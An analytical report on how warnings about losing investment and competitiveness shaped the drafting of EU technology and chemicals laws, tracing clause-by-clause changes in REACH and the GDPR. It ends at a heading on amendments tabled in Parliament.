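# How competitiveness arguments have shaped the final text of technology regulations

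## What a competitiveness argument is and how to trace its effect on a law

A competitiveness argument is a warning that a law will send investment, jobs or technical leadership to other countries. Companies and ministries often make this argument when a government drafts a law on a technology, and lawmakers often rewrite clauses while they are hearing it. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, began as a 2012 draft by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Under one clause in the draft, an imbalance of power between a person and the organisation asking for their data would count in judging whether the person had consented freely. The European Parliament, the elected chamber, removed that clause in 2014, and the final 2016 law mentions such an imbalance only in its preamble.

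Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, compared the drafts of the GDPR with the papers that lobbyists sent to Brussels. The American Chamber of Commerce, the consumer-credit association Eurofinas and the insurers' association Insurance Europe had all supported dropping the clause. Their support makes business influence plausible, but it does not show that their request caused the deletion. It is even weaker evidence that concern about foreign rivals did, because an insurer may oppose a rule simply because it costs money.

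### Three forms of the argument, and two replies

The simplest competitiveness argument is that testing, paperwork and safer materials are expensive, so a company that can make the same goods elsewhere will move production there. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the rule governs production or the product. A limit on factory emissions binds only factories inside the border, so a company can avoid it by leaving. A product rule also binds imports, so moving abroad does not avoid the cost of complying for goods sold at home.

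Other speakers worry that regulation slows innovation. They argue that a company loses months if it needs prior approval (a public authority's permission before it sells a product), that money spent on compliance does not go to research, and that small firms suffer most because they spread the same fixed cost over fewer sales. These problems would hurt even a country with no rivals. The argument becomes one about competitiveness once the speaker adds that firms elsewhere face no such delay.

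The remaining form of the argument is about states. It claims that a rule will let a rival power permanently take the lead in a technology that matters for security or for setting later rules. This claim is the hardest to test because the outcome lies years ahead. It holds only if the rule slows the leading state by more than its current lead and the rival does not slow itself down with rules of its own.

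In practice, people mix these claims. A typical example is the Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report on reopening the EU's medical device rules. The Council is the body of national governments that amends and adopts EU laws jointly with Parliament. Its report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), cites an aim to foster innovation, a risk of losing competitiveness to other regions, and shortages of critical devices after the existing rules took effect. The shortages belong to a different kind of claim, the workability argument that a rule cannot be carried out as written, regardless of what rivals do, for example because inspectors or standards are lacking.

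Companies can sometimes influence a law without asking for changes. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes "structural power", the influence firms have merely because governments care where they invest. A ministry that expects a rule to make a factory close may soften the rule before anyone asks.

One standard reply is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, who proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. Pollution is often wasted material, so a rule that makes managers look for it may reveal savings they had missed. Firms that adapt early can also sell their solutions when other countries adopt similar rules. Economists distinguish a weak version, in which rules spur some innovation, from a strong one, in which the gains exceed the cost of complying. They have found more support for the weak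 version. The obvious objection is that profit-seeking firms would already have found such savings. Porter answered that managers have limited attention and poor information. He also said that the rule must set the result and let firms choose the method, a condition that people who cite him sometimes omit.

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the other reply, which she called the Brussels effect. A large market can spread its rules abroad because firms that want to sell there must comply wherever they are based, and if one version of a product is cheaper to make than two, they apply the strict rule worldwide. Other governments may then copy it. The GDPR covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and Hildén notes that many countries have adopted or planned similar laws, partly to keep data flowing from the EU. The Brussels effect answers the cost argument well, because firms can't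 avoid the rules by moving away, but it answers the other arguments less well. A firm doesn't spread the rule if it can cheaply build a separate version or afford to skip the market, and even when a region's rules do spread worldwide, foreign companies may still make the products.

### How a law gets its text, and where the text can change unseen

An EU regulation begins as a proposal from the Commission, which in principle has the sole right to make one. The Commission's internal Better Regulation rules call for a public consultation and an impact assessment, after which its departments comment on the draft. Lobbying at this stage leaves little trace in later versions. A company that the proposal already suits has no reason to campaign, so an observer may wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

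The Commission can also skip steps. In February 2025 it proposed a package of cuts to companies' environmental and human-rights duties without an impact assessment, and gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) examines this and two other hurried proposals and concludes that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons for urgency, but agreed to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions.

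Parliament and the Council then work on the proposal separately. In Parliament, one member of the responsible committee (the rapporteur) drafts its position, other members table amendments, and the committee votes in public. In the Council, officials from the national ministries go through the text in working parties, ambassadors settle most of what remains, and ministers approve the outcome. Only the formal meetings of ministers are open (El Harch, *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*), and the working papers are often the only written evidence of what each government wanted. The EU's General Court has twice ruled against the Council for withholding such papers. In January 2023 it found that none of the Council's grounds showed a concrete threat to the legislative process (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Council must grant access to documents*, 2023),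 and in October 2025 it annulled another refusal. Lobbyists' letters to ministers are made public even more rarely. Competitiveness arguments therefore leave the thinnest record in the Council, where governments represent their own industries.

Negotiators reconcile the two texts in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024; of the 415 legislative files in that period, 118 needed none. Parliament and the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading, the earliest stage at which they can agree. The full Parliament has little control over the process. Its members challenged 20 of the committees' 187 negotiating mandates and lost every time.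 The final votes also change little, as the European Ombudsman observed in a 2016 decision on trilogues, because each side bargains on the understanding that the other will adopt the deal as it stands. The adopted text may still leave much open, and officials, standards bodies and company experts fill in the details afterwards.

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill, a committee holds hearings and rewrites it in a session called a markup, and the full chamber votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. If their versions differ, a conference committee or, more often today, party leaders and committee chairs work out a compromise largely in private. Leaders may also fold a bill into a package that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, so it gets no separate vote. The president then signs or vetoes the final bill.

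State procedure is similar, but some local differences affect tracing. California publishes every amended version of a bill with its date, so anyone can compare them line by line. The reasons for the changes are harder to find, because the appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and decide them all in one sitting without testimony, passing some only with amendments that leaders have settled beforehand. In New York, the governor can negotiate changes after both houses have passed a bill, and sign it in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it in its next session.

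### When a change counts as the argument's work

Four conditions have to hold before anyone can put a change in a clause down to the competitiveness argument.

1. The clause differs between two dated versions of the text.
2. The argument reached the people who decided on the clause before they changed it.
3. Those people gave it as their reason.
4. Rival explanations fit the change less well. The usual rivals are workability, legal limits such as treaties and court rulings, and governments' wish to keep powers for themselves.

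These conditions draw on the three methods that Dür reviews, each of which has a different weakness. Researchers who follow a decision step by step tend to find too little influence, because closed meetings leave gaps in the evidence. Those who measure how close the outcome came to a group's wishes tend to find too much, because public opinion or a court may have brought about the same outcome anyway. Surveys of who has influence record reputations, and respondents have motives to shade their answers, since associations like to impress their members and officials like to look independent. A reason that a minister gave in the week of the decision is therefore better evidence than one recalled in an interview years later.

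If the text changed and the timing fits but no decision-maker's reason is on record, the argument's influence is unproven, which is different from finding that it had none. Position papers sent to members of Parliament, like those on the GDPR's consent clause, can show only whether the argument arrived in time, and only if they mention foreign rivals. A member who thought "imbalance of power" was too vague for a court to apply would have deleted the phrase for that reason alone. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business got its way less often than citizen groups across many EU laws, so its success can't be presumed either.

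Matching wording is weaker evidence of influence on a law than it seems. During the GDPR negotiations, the activist project Lobbyplag found that members of Parliament had copied lobbyists' sentences into their amendments. Several conservatives tabled a definition of "pseudonymous data" identical to the American Chamber of Commerce's, while Green and Pirate members copied from digital-rights groups. But tabling an amendment is easy, and members table thousands. Hildén ran plagiarism software on the changes that the full Parliament adopted and found little overlap with the leaked lobby papers. The highest match was 16%, with the digital-rights group EDRI. The American Chamber's was 12%, mostly phrases that both texts had taken from the Commission's draft. After reading the two texts, Hildén judged only one passage close enough to call copied.

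A member may also borrow wording to express a view they already hold, and a lobbyist may win a point that a parliamentary lawyer then rewords. The software compared only text that Parliament had added, so it could not detect deletions, which are often what an industry wants. It would have missed the consent clause.

### Six outcomes

A clause can meet one of six fates between the first published draft and the adopted law.

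| Outcome | What happened to the clause |
|---|---|
| Removed | The duty is absent from the binding articles of the adopted text. |
| Narrowed | The duty survives, but a threshold (a size, quantity or computing limit below which it does not apply), an exemption or softer wording leaves less under it. |
| Postponed | The duty survives and starts later. |
| Moved to a code or standard | The law keeps a general duty, and a code of practice (a detailed, usually voluntary document) or a technical standard supplies the content. |
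| Unchanged | The duty survives in substance as first proposed. |
| Strengthened | The duty covers more, demands more or carries heavier penalties. |

A reopened law is one that lawmakers amend or postpone before or soon after its duties take effect. The starting point for tracing changes to it is the adopted text. If a clause stays the same, a group that defended it can look inactive, even though the group may have spent all its effort preventing a worse version.

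Postponing a rule can be a first step toward cutting it or postponing it again. In April 2025, EU lawmakers delayed the reporting and due-diligence duties in that year's sustainability package, and in February 2026 they adopted cuts to the duties themselves. They had already postponed revised rules on labelling chemicals to January 2028 when ministers moved the date again, to January 2030 (*EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

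### The EU's simplification programme

Both delays come from a programme under which the EU is reopening laws across many fields. The policy analysts Salter and Traore trace the programme to the Draghi report of September 2024, in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, told the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in productivity, partly because of the burden of its rules. Two months later, in Budapest, national leaders called for a "simplification revolution", which the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* presents as the programme's political mandate. In January 2025 the Commission turned that call into a plan, the Competitiveness Compass.

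The European Commission aims to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, which would save €37.5 billion a year. Its main tool is the omnibus, a package that amends several existing laws at once. The Commission proposed twelve between February 2025 and June 2026. It estimates that they would save €14 billion a year, including savings from packages that Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt. The estimate covers administrative costs avoided, not investment gained.

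The digital omnibus of November 2025 reopened the AI Act, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. A companion proposal on data and cybersecurity rules, including the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The medical device proposal of December 2025 also follows the Compass, though it came in a separate health package. Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal early in 2027.

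Laws reopened this way almost automatically meet two of the four conditions. Competitiveness is the programme's declared purpose, so the argument has plainly reached the people deciding, and they readily give it as their reason. The main task is to weigh the rival explanations. Haste has made this harder, because the Commission would normally use an impact assessment to set out what problem a change is meant to solve. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise new rules, has sent the EU institutions recommendations on the process. Regelrådet's *RegWatchEurope scrutiny of the omnibus for simplification process* (2026) describes the handling of the packages as different from ordinary lawmaking from the outset. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, reported that the Commission's plans for 2027 again present simplification as a way to raise competitiveness,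 and that it has withdrawn 18 legislative proposals.

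## EU chemicals law: REACH

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's main law on chemicals. Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2006, nearly six years after the Commission first set out the plan. The case is unusually easy to trace because the Commission published a complete draft online in May 2003, took comments for eight weeks, and proposed a much lighter text in October. Comparing the two texts shows what the Commission changed while lobbying was at its heaviest.

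### What companies must do

Registration is the core of the law. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must send a dossier on its properties, hazards and uses to the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki. The company may not sell the substance without registering it. Testing requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a chemical safety report, which for hazardous substances describes how people and the environment are exposed to them and how to control the risk.

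During evaluation, the agency examines a share of these dossiers and every proposal for new animal tests, while national authorities investigate substances they suspect are harmful. Authorisation applies to "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. Once the EU has put a substance on its authorisation list, a company needs the Commission's permission for each use. Under restriction, by contrast, a use stays legal until the EU limits or bans it.

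Before REACH, a company had to test a new chemical once it sold 10 kg a year. The 100,106 substances already on the market in September 1981 were exempt, although they made up more than 99% of the volume sold. The European Commission observed in *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) that authorities could order tests on an old substance only after proving that it might pose a serious risk, which they could hardly ever do without test results. From 1993 they selected 140 old substances for full assessment, and EUbusiness, a news site, counted final reports on about 70. REACH instead made companies supply the evidence before selling a substance.

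### The bargain of 2001

In 2001 the Commission's enterprise and environment departments jointly wrote a White Paper, a policy plan that comes before a legal proposal. According to Hey, Jacob and Volkery (2006), in *Better regulation by new governance hybrids?*, the enterprise department saw the tests on new chemicals as a barrier to innovation and a handicap in competing with other trading blocs, while the environment department wanted data on old substances. The White Paper met both departments' main aims by proposing to raise the testing threshold for new chemicals from 10 kg to 1 tonne and to make companies register about 30,000 old ones.

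The higher registration threshold is the clearest effect of the competitiveness argument on REACH. Officials made the argument while they were drafting the text and gave it as their reason for the change. The Commission later said that the old rules had left the EU industry behind those of the United States and Japan. The wish to spare laboratory animals also favoured a higher threshold, but it doesn't explain why the enterprise department made this its priority. The change also reduced the safety data that companies had to provide. More than half of the new substances notified under the old rules fell below a tonne, so chemicals like them would no longer need any registration.

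The White Paper set the data requirements by quantity. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, companies would supply basic data, mostly from non-animal tests. From 10 tonnes they would run a standard package of tests costing about €85,000 per substance, and from 100 tonnes they would add studies of long-term effects. The Commission estimated that testing all the old substances would cost €2.1 billion up to 2012.

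Accounts differ on what the White Paper proposed for replacing dangerous chemicals. *Bulldozing REACH* (2005), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, says that companies would have had to replace the most dangerous substances wherever a safer one was viable. The White Paper itself only aims to "encourage" replacement, and it lists the lack of safer chemicals as one of several points to weigh before allowing a use. Hey and his co-authors report that the Commission had dropped the idea of compulsory replacement quite early. If so, it made that concession before any draft was published, and a comparison of published texts can't detect it.

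Environment ministers in June 2001 and Parliament that November asked for a stricter law than the White Paper proposed. Over the next two years, pressure shifted toward a less strict one.

### The industry's forecasts

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, led the opposition. Its president from June 2002 was Eggert Voscherau of the German company BASF, who held the plan up against the Lisbon Agenda, the EU leaders' promise of 2000 to make Europe the world's most competitive economy by 2010. In July 2003 he said that the proposals would "de-industrialise Europe". National industry federations hired consultants to put numbers on the claim:

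- In December 2002 Arthur D. Little, working for the German industry federation, forecast in its worst case the loss of 2.35 million German jobs and more than 20% of production. Its second study, in August 2003, lowered the figure to 1.7 million jobs.
- In April 2003 Mercer forecast for the French chemical industry a cost of €29–54 billion over ten years and 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs.

Estimates of REACH's economic cost depend mostly on how many substances producers would stop selling. Because the testing cost is fixed, it is higher per tonne for products with small sales. At €85,000, the standard package comes to €8,500 per tonne of a year's sales for a company that sells 10 tonnes, and to under €950 for one that sells 90. If the producer drops the substance, its customers have to rework every mixture that contains it. Consultants at Arthur D. Little assumed that this would happen often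 and that the losses would multiply along the supply chain. A group of German research institutes objected that the firm's model was static and left out industry's capacity to innovate.

The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) accepted part of the industry's reasoning, that a producer might drop a substance even if it was worth more to customers than the tests cost, because supply chains are long and customers keep their recipes secret. But the Commission's model predicted that only 1–2% of substances would disappear. The two sides were also estimating the costs of different texts, since the consultants used the White Paper and the May draft, while the Commission used its less demanding proposal.

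### Washington's campaign

The US chemical industry opposed REACH because it covers imports. In April 2004 Democratic staff in the US Congress published *A Special Interest Case Study*, a House Committee on Government Reform report on how the Bush administration had helped the industry. The report draws on documents the staff received from a small environmental organisation, which had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and anonymous sources. It is a partisan work from an election year, but it quotes cables and e-mails at length.

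On 21 March 2002 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told 36 US diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise objections with their host governments. He wrote in his cable that $8.8 billion worth of products were at risk, a figure from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's association. The staff found no sign that anyone in government had checked it. In early 2003 a US trade official asked the industry for "themes" the government could use. Companies and associations presented 11 on 3 April, and Powell sent all of them to posts inside the EU in a second cable on 29 April.

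An e-mail about the April meeting listed the governments to target: Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland, all large producers or users of chemicals. Its author reasoned that only ministers or heads of government could stand up to Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner. The United States was worried about its own exports, but it urged Europeans to consider their own competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Powell's advice that national governments would be more sensitive than Commission officials to the effects on EU competitiveness.

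### From the May draft to the October proposal

At their summit in March 2003, EU leaders put competitiveness at the centre of EU policy and asked the new Competitiveness Council, made up mainly of economy and industry ministers, to take part in the work on REACH. Until then, environment ministers had largely handled it.

The trade press saw the 1,200-page draft of May 2003 as a retreat from the White Paper. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry wins concessions in EU chemical regs* (2003), the Commission had exempted from full registration more than half of all polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, and some 70,000 intermediates, which companies make only to turn into other chemicals.

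The May draft would have required manufacturers and "downstream users", the firms that buy chemicals to work with, to assess the safety of every substance and pass a safety report along the supply chain. It also contained a general duty of care, which obliged companies to handle chemicals safely beyond the law's specific requirements. The Commission estimated that the draft would cost the chemical industry €12.6 billion over 11 years. That spring, Cefic estimated the direct costs at only €4 billion, but put the total for European manufacturers at €24 billion over 20 years.

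The consultation on REACH drew more than 6,000 responses before it closed on 10 July 2003. On 20 September, British prime minister Tony Blair, French president Jacques Chirac and German chancellor Gerhard Schröder wrote jointly to Romano Prodi, the Commission's president. They were worried about "risks of deindustrialization" and a loss of international competitiveness (Leblond, 2003, *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*), and asked the Commission to assess how its major projects would affect industry.

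The Commission adopted its formal proposal on 29 October. It listed the changes in a question-and-answer paper issued with *Commission's proposal on Chemicals* (2003), a speech by the enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen. The proposal no longer required registration or evaluation of polymers, and it removed the duty of care. It also dropped safety reports and cut testing for substances in quantities below 10 tonnes, which made up about 20,000 of the 30,000 substances. Downstream users could normally rely on their supplier's assessment.

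Liikanen said that the changes had cut the estimated cost to the chemical industry by 80%, to €2.3 billion over 11 years. Part of that saving came from assuming that computer models would replace €0.9 billion worth of laboratory tests, rather than from lighter duties. The changes brought the estimate back close to the €2.1 billion in the Commission's 2001 White Paper, though that figure covered only tests. The Commission expected REACH to cost the industry and its customers a combined €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion.

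UNICE, the European employers' federation, complained the same day in *REACH* (2003) that the Commission had still not assessed the full impact or consulted downstream users properly. Environmental groups called the proposal a mere shadow of the earlier plans.

### What the leaders and the lobbyists can take credit for

The dates make it unlikely that the three leaders' letter caused the October cuts. Environmental Expert's *REACH Heads Back to the Drawing Board*, a survey of governments' comments from that autumn, reported that the Commission was already redrafting during September. Press coverage of the changes, including the exemption for polymers, appeared on 25 September, five days after the letter, which is too little time to rewrite a 1,200-page draft. The letter more likely made it hard for the Commission to reverse the changes.

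National governments had asked for most of these cuts during the consultation. Germany proposed exempting polymers until scientists had suitable criteria for identifying the dangerous ones, and the Commission's October text did almost exactly that. Powell had also asked in the April cable to exempt some polymers, but the May draft, published a week later, still included many of them.

The US documents prove that the argument reached European governments, but they are weaker evidence that it changed the text. The congressional staff paired American requests with European changes, and some do match: the change on polymers, the looser rules on chemicals in finished goods, and a new impact assessment. But European companies and governments wanted the same things. The American Chemistry Council told its members that its campaign had won "significant concessions", but a trade association has an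 incentive to claim success. The Council failed completely in its larger aim of replacing compulsory registration with voluntary measures.

Liikanen defended the cuts with the cost form of the competitiveness argument, saying they would keep substances on the market and protect innovation among the firms that use them. But Commission officials wrote in the impact assessment that they had seen no convincing evidence that foreign rivals posed a real problem within Europe. Importers would face the same duties as EU producers, and the added costs were small compared with wages or exchange rates. They accepted that European exporters might lose some sales abroad to companies that did not sell in Europe. These findings concerned the lightened proposal, so the Commission may have judged the May draft more harshly.

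### Small firms, the agency and other explanations

Concern for small companies is the strongest alternative explanation for the cuts below 10 tonnes. These companies tend to sell low-volume chemicals, and the Commission wrote that the risk of losing substances from the market had been especially high in that band. Governments also worried about how safety reports would affect small firms. Austria thought the reports demanded too much effort, and the Netherlands feared that small producers would close, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. These complaints concern cost and competition inside Europe and would hold even if the EU had no foreign rivals.

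The burden on the new agency explains the polymer exemption better than foreign competition does. Some producers warned that manufacturers would register each polymer separately to protect their secrets, which could bring up to 200,000 registrations, while the Commission had planned for about 30,000 ordinary substances. Polymers are also difficult to analyse, and officials had no agreed method for identifying the dangerous ones. This argument is about workability, although the producers making it wanted to avoid the cost.

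Legal certainty is the only recorded reason for changing the duty of care. The Commission announced a "deletion" in its question-and-answer paper, but officials called the same change a clarification in the impact assessment. Industry may have wanted the clause removed, but nothing shows that concern about foreign competitors led to its removal.

The Commission could have foreseen a weakness in replacing safety reports with the older safety data sheets. Research by Britain's Health and Safety Executive among small firms with high levels of chemical-related illness had found significant errors in 35% of the sheets they received. The sheets were too technical, so workers rarely used them.

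Other industry demands failed. Some companies wanted to raise the registration threshold from 1 tonne to 10, but it stayed at 1 tonne. The industry also wanted to limit authorisation to the best-proven carcinogens and similar substances, but no government supported the narrower list. The threat of relocation was also weaker than in many debates, because REACH regulates products, including imports.

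Hey and his colleagues give another reason why the core of REACH survived. The Commission's enterprise department had co-written the proposal, so it had to defend even the parts it disliked. Until 2005, this left the industry without its natural ally inside the Commission.

### Parliament and the Council, 2004–2006

Parliament did not vote on REACH before the June 2004 elections. Corporate Europe Observatory blames lobbying for much of the delay, and Hey et al. report that the more industry-friendly committees hoped for a better majority after the elections. The Competitiveness Council led the negotiations among ministers, but this mattered less at first than environmentalists had feared. Several countries sent environment officials to the negotiations, and the working groups looked for savings that would not reduce protection.

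Britain and Hungary proposed "one substance, one registration", under which all producers of a chemical would share their data and submit them together. One estimate put the saving at up to 30% of registration costs. Companies could opt out if joint submission would cost too much or reveal commercial secrets.

The larger cut to the testing requirements came in autumn 2005. Germany was about to change its government, and the British presidency of the Council feared that the new government would reopen the whole negotiation. To reach a deal first, the presidency gave up much of the testing of low-volume substances. By then the Commission's enterprise department had also sided with industry. In Parliament, Guido Sacconi, rapporteur for the environment committee, and Hartmut Nassauer, his opponent and rapporteur for the internal market committee, agreed on a similar compromise, which passed by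 a large majority on 17 November.

The result was a two-level rule for quantities between 1 and 10 tonnes. A company must supply the full data for a new substance, or for an old one that meets certain warning criteria. For any other old substance, it supplies only physical and chemical properties and any other information it already has. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the purpose was to reduce costs, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Denmark and Sweden wanted the full data wherever many people would come into contact with a substance, but they were in the minority.

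The competitiveness argument probably influenced this change indirectly. It had moved the proposal to economy ministers and hardened the positions of large producing countries, which the presidency then took into account when bargaining. Ministers cited small firms as their reason for the change, and the German election determined its timing. None of these factors explains the change by itself.

The authorisation rules, by contrast, became stricter during the negotiations. Under the October 2003 proposal, a company could obtain permission by showing that it adequately controlled the risk, even if a safer substance existed. Environmental groups called this a loophole, because nobody can reliably control a chemical that does not break down and builds up in animals and people. Parliament voted by a narrow majority to refuse permission wherever a suitable alternative existed. The Council did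 not go that far, but it closed the "adequate control" route for persistent, accumulating substances and for those with no known safe dose. It also required every applicant to analyse the alternatives.

The law of December 2006 follows the Council on these points but makes one concession to Parliament by requiring applicants whose analysis finds a suitable alternative to submit a plan for switching to it. The Commission can still allow a dangerous substance even when a safer one exists, if the applicant can use the "adequate control" route. Applicants who cannot use that route must show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative is available.

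Cost helps explain why lawmakers could tighten the authorisation rules while loosening those on registration. The Commission expected authorisation to cover at most 1,500 substances, compared with 30,000 for registration, and the industry's cost forecasts were based mainly on testing and the loss of low-volume products. The evidence of harm was also easier to grasp, since researchers had found persistent chemicals in breast milk and Arctic animals.

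Concern about foreign competition could also favour stricter rules. Nearly everyone in the 2003 consultation wanted some control over dangerous substances in imported goods, partly to protect health and partly so that European manufacturers would not have to compete with untested products. In 2005 most governments agreed that companies should notify the agency when their articles contained substances of very high concern, unless they could rule out exposure.

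### The revision since 2020

The exemption for polymers was meant to last until the Commission had a practical way of selecting the dangerous ones. In its chemicals strategy of October 2020, the Commission promised to require registration of some polymers in a wider revision of REACH. It planned a proposal for 2022, then for late 2023, but left office without making one. The next Commission, also led by Ursula von der Leyen, presented the revision mainly as a simplification and scheduled it for the end of 2025. That September its internal quality panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the impact assessment, and the Commission made no proposal that year. As of December 2026, polymers remain exempt from registration.

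The industry's case against ending the exemption for polymers again rests on testing costs. Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) put the one-off cost of registering the smaller polymers at more than €30 billion, about 90% of it for generating data. That is about 13 times the Commission's 2003 estimate for REACH as a whole, before inflation. Cefic's estimate assumes that a polymer would need much the same data as any other chemical, so a law with lighter requirements would cost less.

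The chemicals omnibus of July 2025, a separate proposal in the EU's simplification programme, would change the rules on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertilisers but leave REACH's main duties unchanged. Its labelling part is furthest along in the legislative process, and ministers now want the already postponed label rules to start in January 2030.

### The clauses compared

| Clause | Starting text | October 2003 proposal | Parliament and Council, 2005 | Law of 2006 and outcome | Best-supported cause |
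|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing threshold for new chemicals | 10 kg under the old law; 1 tonne in the White Paper | 1 tonne | 1 tonne | 1 tonne. Narrowed from the old law | Competitiveness argument |
| Registration threshold for old chemicals | 1 tonne (White Paper) | 1 tonne | 1 tonne | 1 tonne. Unchanged | Governments did not back the request for 10 tonnes |
| Test data for 1–10 tonnes | Basic safety data for all (White Paper) | Fewer tests | Full data only for new or suspect substances | As in 2005. Narrowed | Cost to small firms; competitiveness argument indirectly |
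| Polymers | Many need registration (May 2003) | Exempt until criteria exist | Exempt | Exempt, subject to review. Removed | Workability and cost |
| Chemical safety reports | All substances, including from downstream users (May 2003) | From 10 tonnes, mainly from the supplier | Downstream users exempt below 1 tonne | As in 2005. Narrowed | Workability and cost to small firms |
| General duty of care | Binding duty (May 2003) | Deleted | No binding duty in the Council's text | Survives only as a principle. Removed | Legal certainty; effect of competitiveness argument unproven |
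| Replacing hazardous substances | Encouraged; lack of alternatives counts (White Paper) | Permission if the company controls the risk | Parliament: refuse if an alternative exists. Council: always analyse alternatives | Analysis always; a plan if an alternative exists. Strengthened | Environmental concern and the lack of safe doses |

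## EU data protection law: the GDPR

Unlike the chemical companies that fought REACH, which had European factories to defend, many of the companies that lobbied hardest on the GDPR were American and wanted to keep using Europeans' data from abroad. Their competitiveness argument was that strict rules would cut Europe off from digital services and transatlantic data flows.

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which each country had written into national law in its own way. An organisation must have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. One is the person's consent. The most flexible, "legitimate interests", lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Organisations must also tell people what they do with their data, keep records and report leaks.

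The Commission made its own economic case for the law, estimating that a single set of rules would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. European telecommunications companies, which compete with American IT firms, strongly supported applying the rules to foreign companies. The EU's Lisbon Treaty of 2009 obliged lawmakers to treat data protection as a fundamental right, so they could not simply sacrifice it for growth.

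Business groups sent the most responses to the public consultations of 2009 and 2011, which drew 167 and 288 respectively. Hildén nevertheless found the Commission's proposal closer to what civil-society groups wanted, so business groups' greater numbers did not give them the most influence at this stage.

### From the leaked draft to the proposal

On 29 November 2011 the Commission's justice department, under Viviane Reding, sent a draft to the other departments for comment. It leaked within days. On 5 December, *EC's data protection draft sheds light on 'right to be forgotten', fines* (Franklin, 2011) reported that companies could face fines of up to 5% of turnover. The Commission published its formal proposal on 25 January 2012.

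The US Department of Commerce lobbied the Commission over the draft regulation. It sent two "informal notes", in late December 2011 and mid-January 2012, and its senior officials telephoned their counterparts in Brussels. In the first note, US officials warned that the draft could harm the "global interoperability" of privacy regimes, according to EPIC's *US Lobbying Against New European Privacy Law* (2011). The digital-rights group EDRi published hostile summaries of both notes, in *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011) and *US continue pushing on EU Commission against Data Protection proposals* (2012). Readers can use these summaries to compare the US requests with the changes to the draft.

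| Clause | Leaked draft, November 2011 | Proposal, January 2012 | US objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 5% of worldwide turnover | 2% | Late breach reports could bring "massive fines" |
| Data requests by foreign authorities | Companies may comply only under a treaty or with a regulator's approval | Clause deleted | It would obstruct investigations and put firms with US offices in difficulty |
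| Reporting a data breach | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours "where feasible", with reasons for any delay | 24 hours is too short and would cause false alarms |
| Right to be forgotten | Whoever published the data must get links and copies erased | They must inform others who use the data | Impracticable, and a threat to free speech |
| Parental consent online | For all under-18s | For under-13s | Teenagers differ from small children; US law sets the age at 13 |
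| Consent | Must be explicit | Must be explicit | A single standard would overburden people |

Five of the six clauses changed in the direction US officials wanted, and the argument came early enough to influence them. But the decision-makers' reasons are on record for only one of the changes.

Article 42 of the leaked draft, the clause on foreign authorities, covered orders under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), so officials called it the "anti-FISA clause". Reding wanted to keep it. Three senior EU officials told the Financial Times (*Washington pushed EU to dilute data protection*) that commissioners from the great majority of member states had opposed it after repeated visits from members of the Obama administration. The opponents thought it would carry little legal weight because the big technology companies kept most of their servers in the United States. They also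 feared it would antagonise an ally and complicate the trade talks they expected.

American pressure therefore very probably led to the clause's removal, but the commissioners' reasons were more about diplomacy and trade than about losing investment to rivals. Technology companies argued that the clause was unworkable because they would have faced an American order to hand over data and a European law forbidding it.

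The evidence on fines is weaker. On 23 January, one week after the second American note, the heads of the commissioners' private offices agreed to lower the maximum from 5% of revenue to 2%. *EC to Release Final Draft Privacy Regulation Jan. 25* (Portier Davis and Alexis, 2012) reported the deal but gave no reason for it, so the argument's influence on the figure is unproven. The cut mattered most to the largest firms. For Google, with about $29 billion of revenue in 2010, it reduced the maximum fine from about $1.45 billion to $580 million.

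An unusually large number of Commission departments gave negative opinions on the draft, and EDRi thought this was partly due to American lobbying. EDRi dates both the trade department's opinion and the first American note to 21 December, so the note itself is very unlikely to have prompted that opinion, although the telephone calls may have. Some late changes clearly suited European firms too. The Commission dropped a requirement to obtain consent before sending direct marketing, and it exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping detailed records.

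### What members of Parliament tabled

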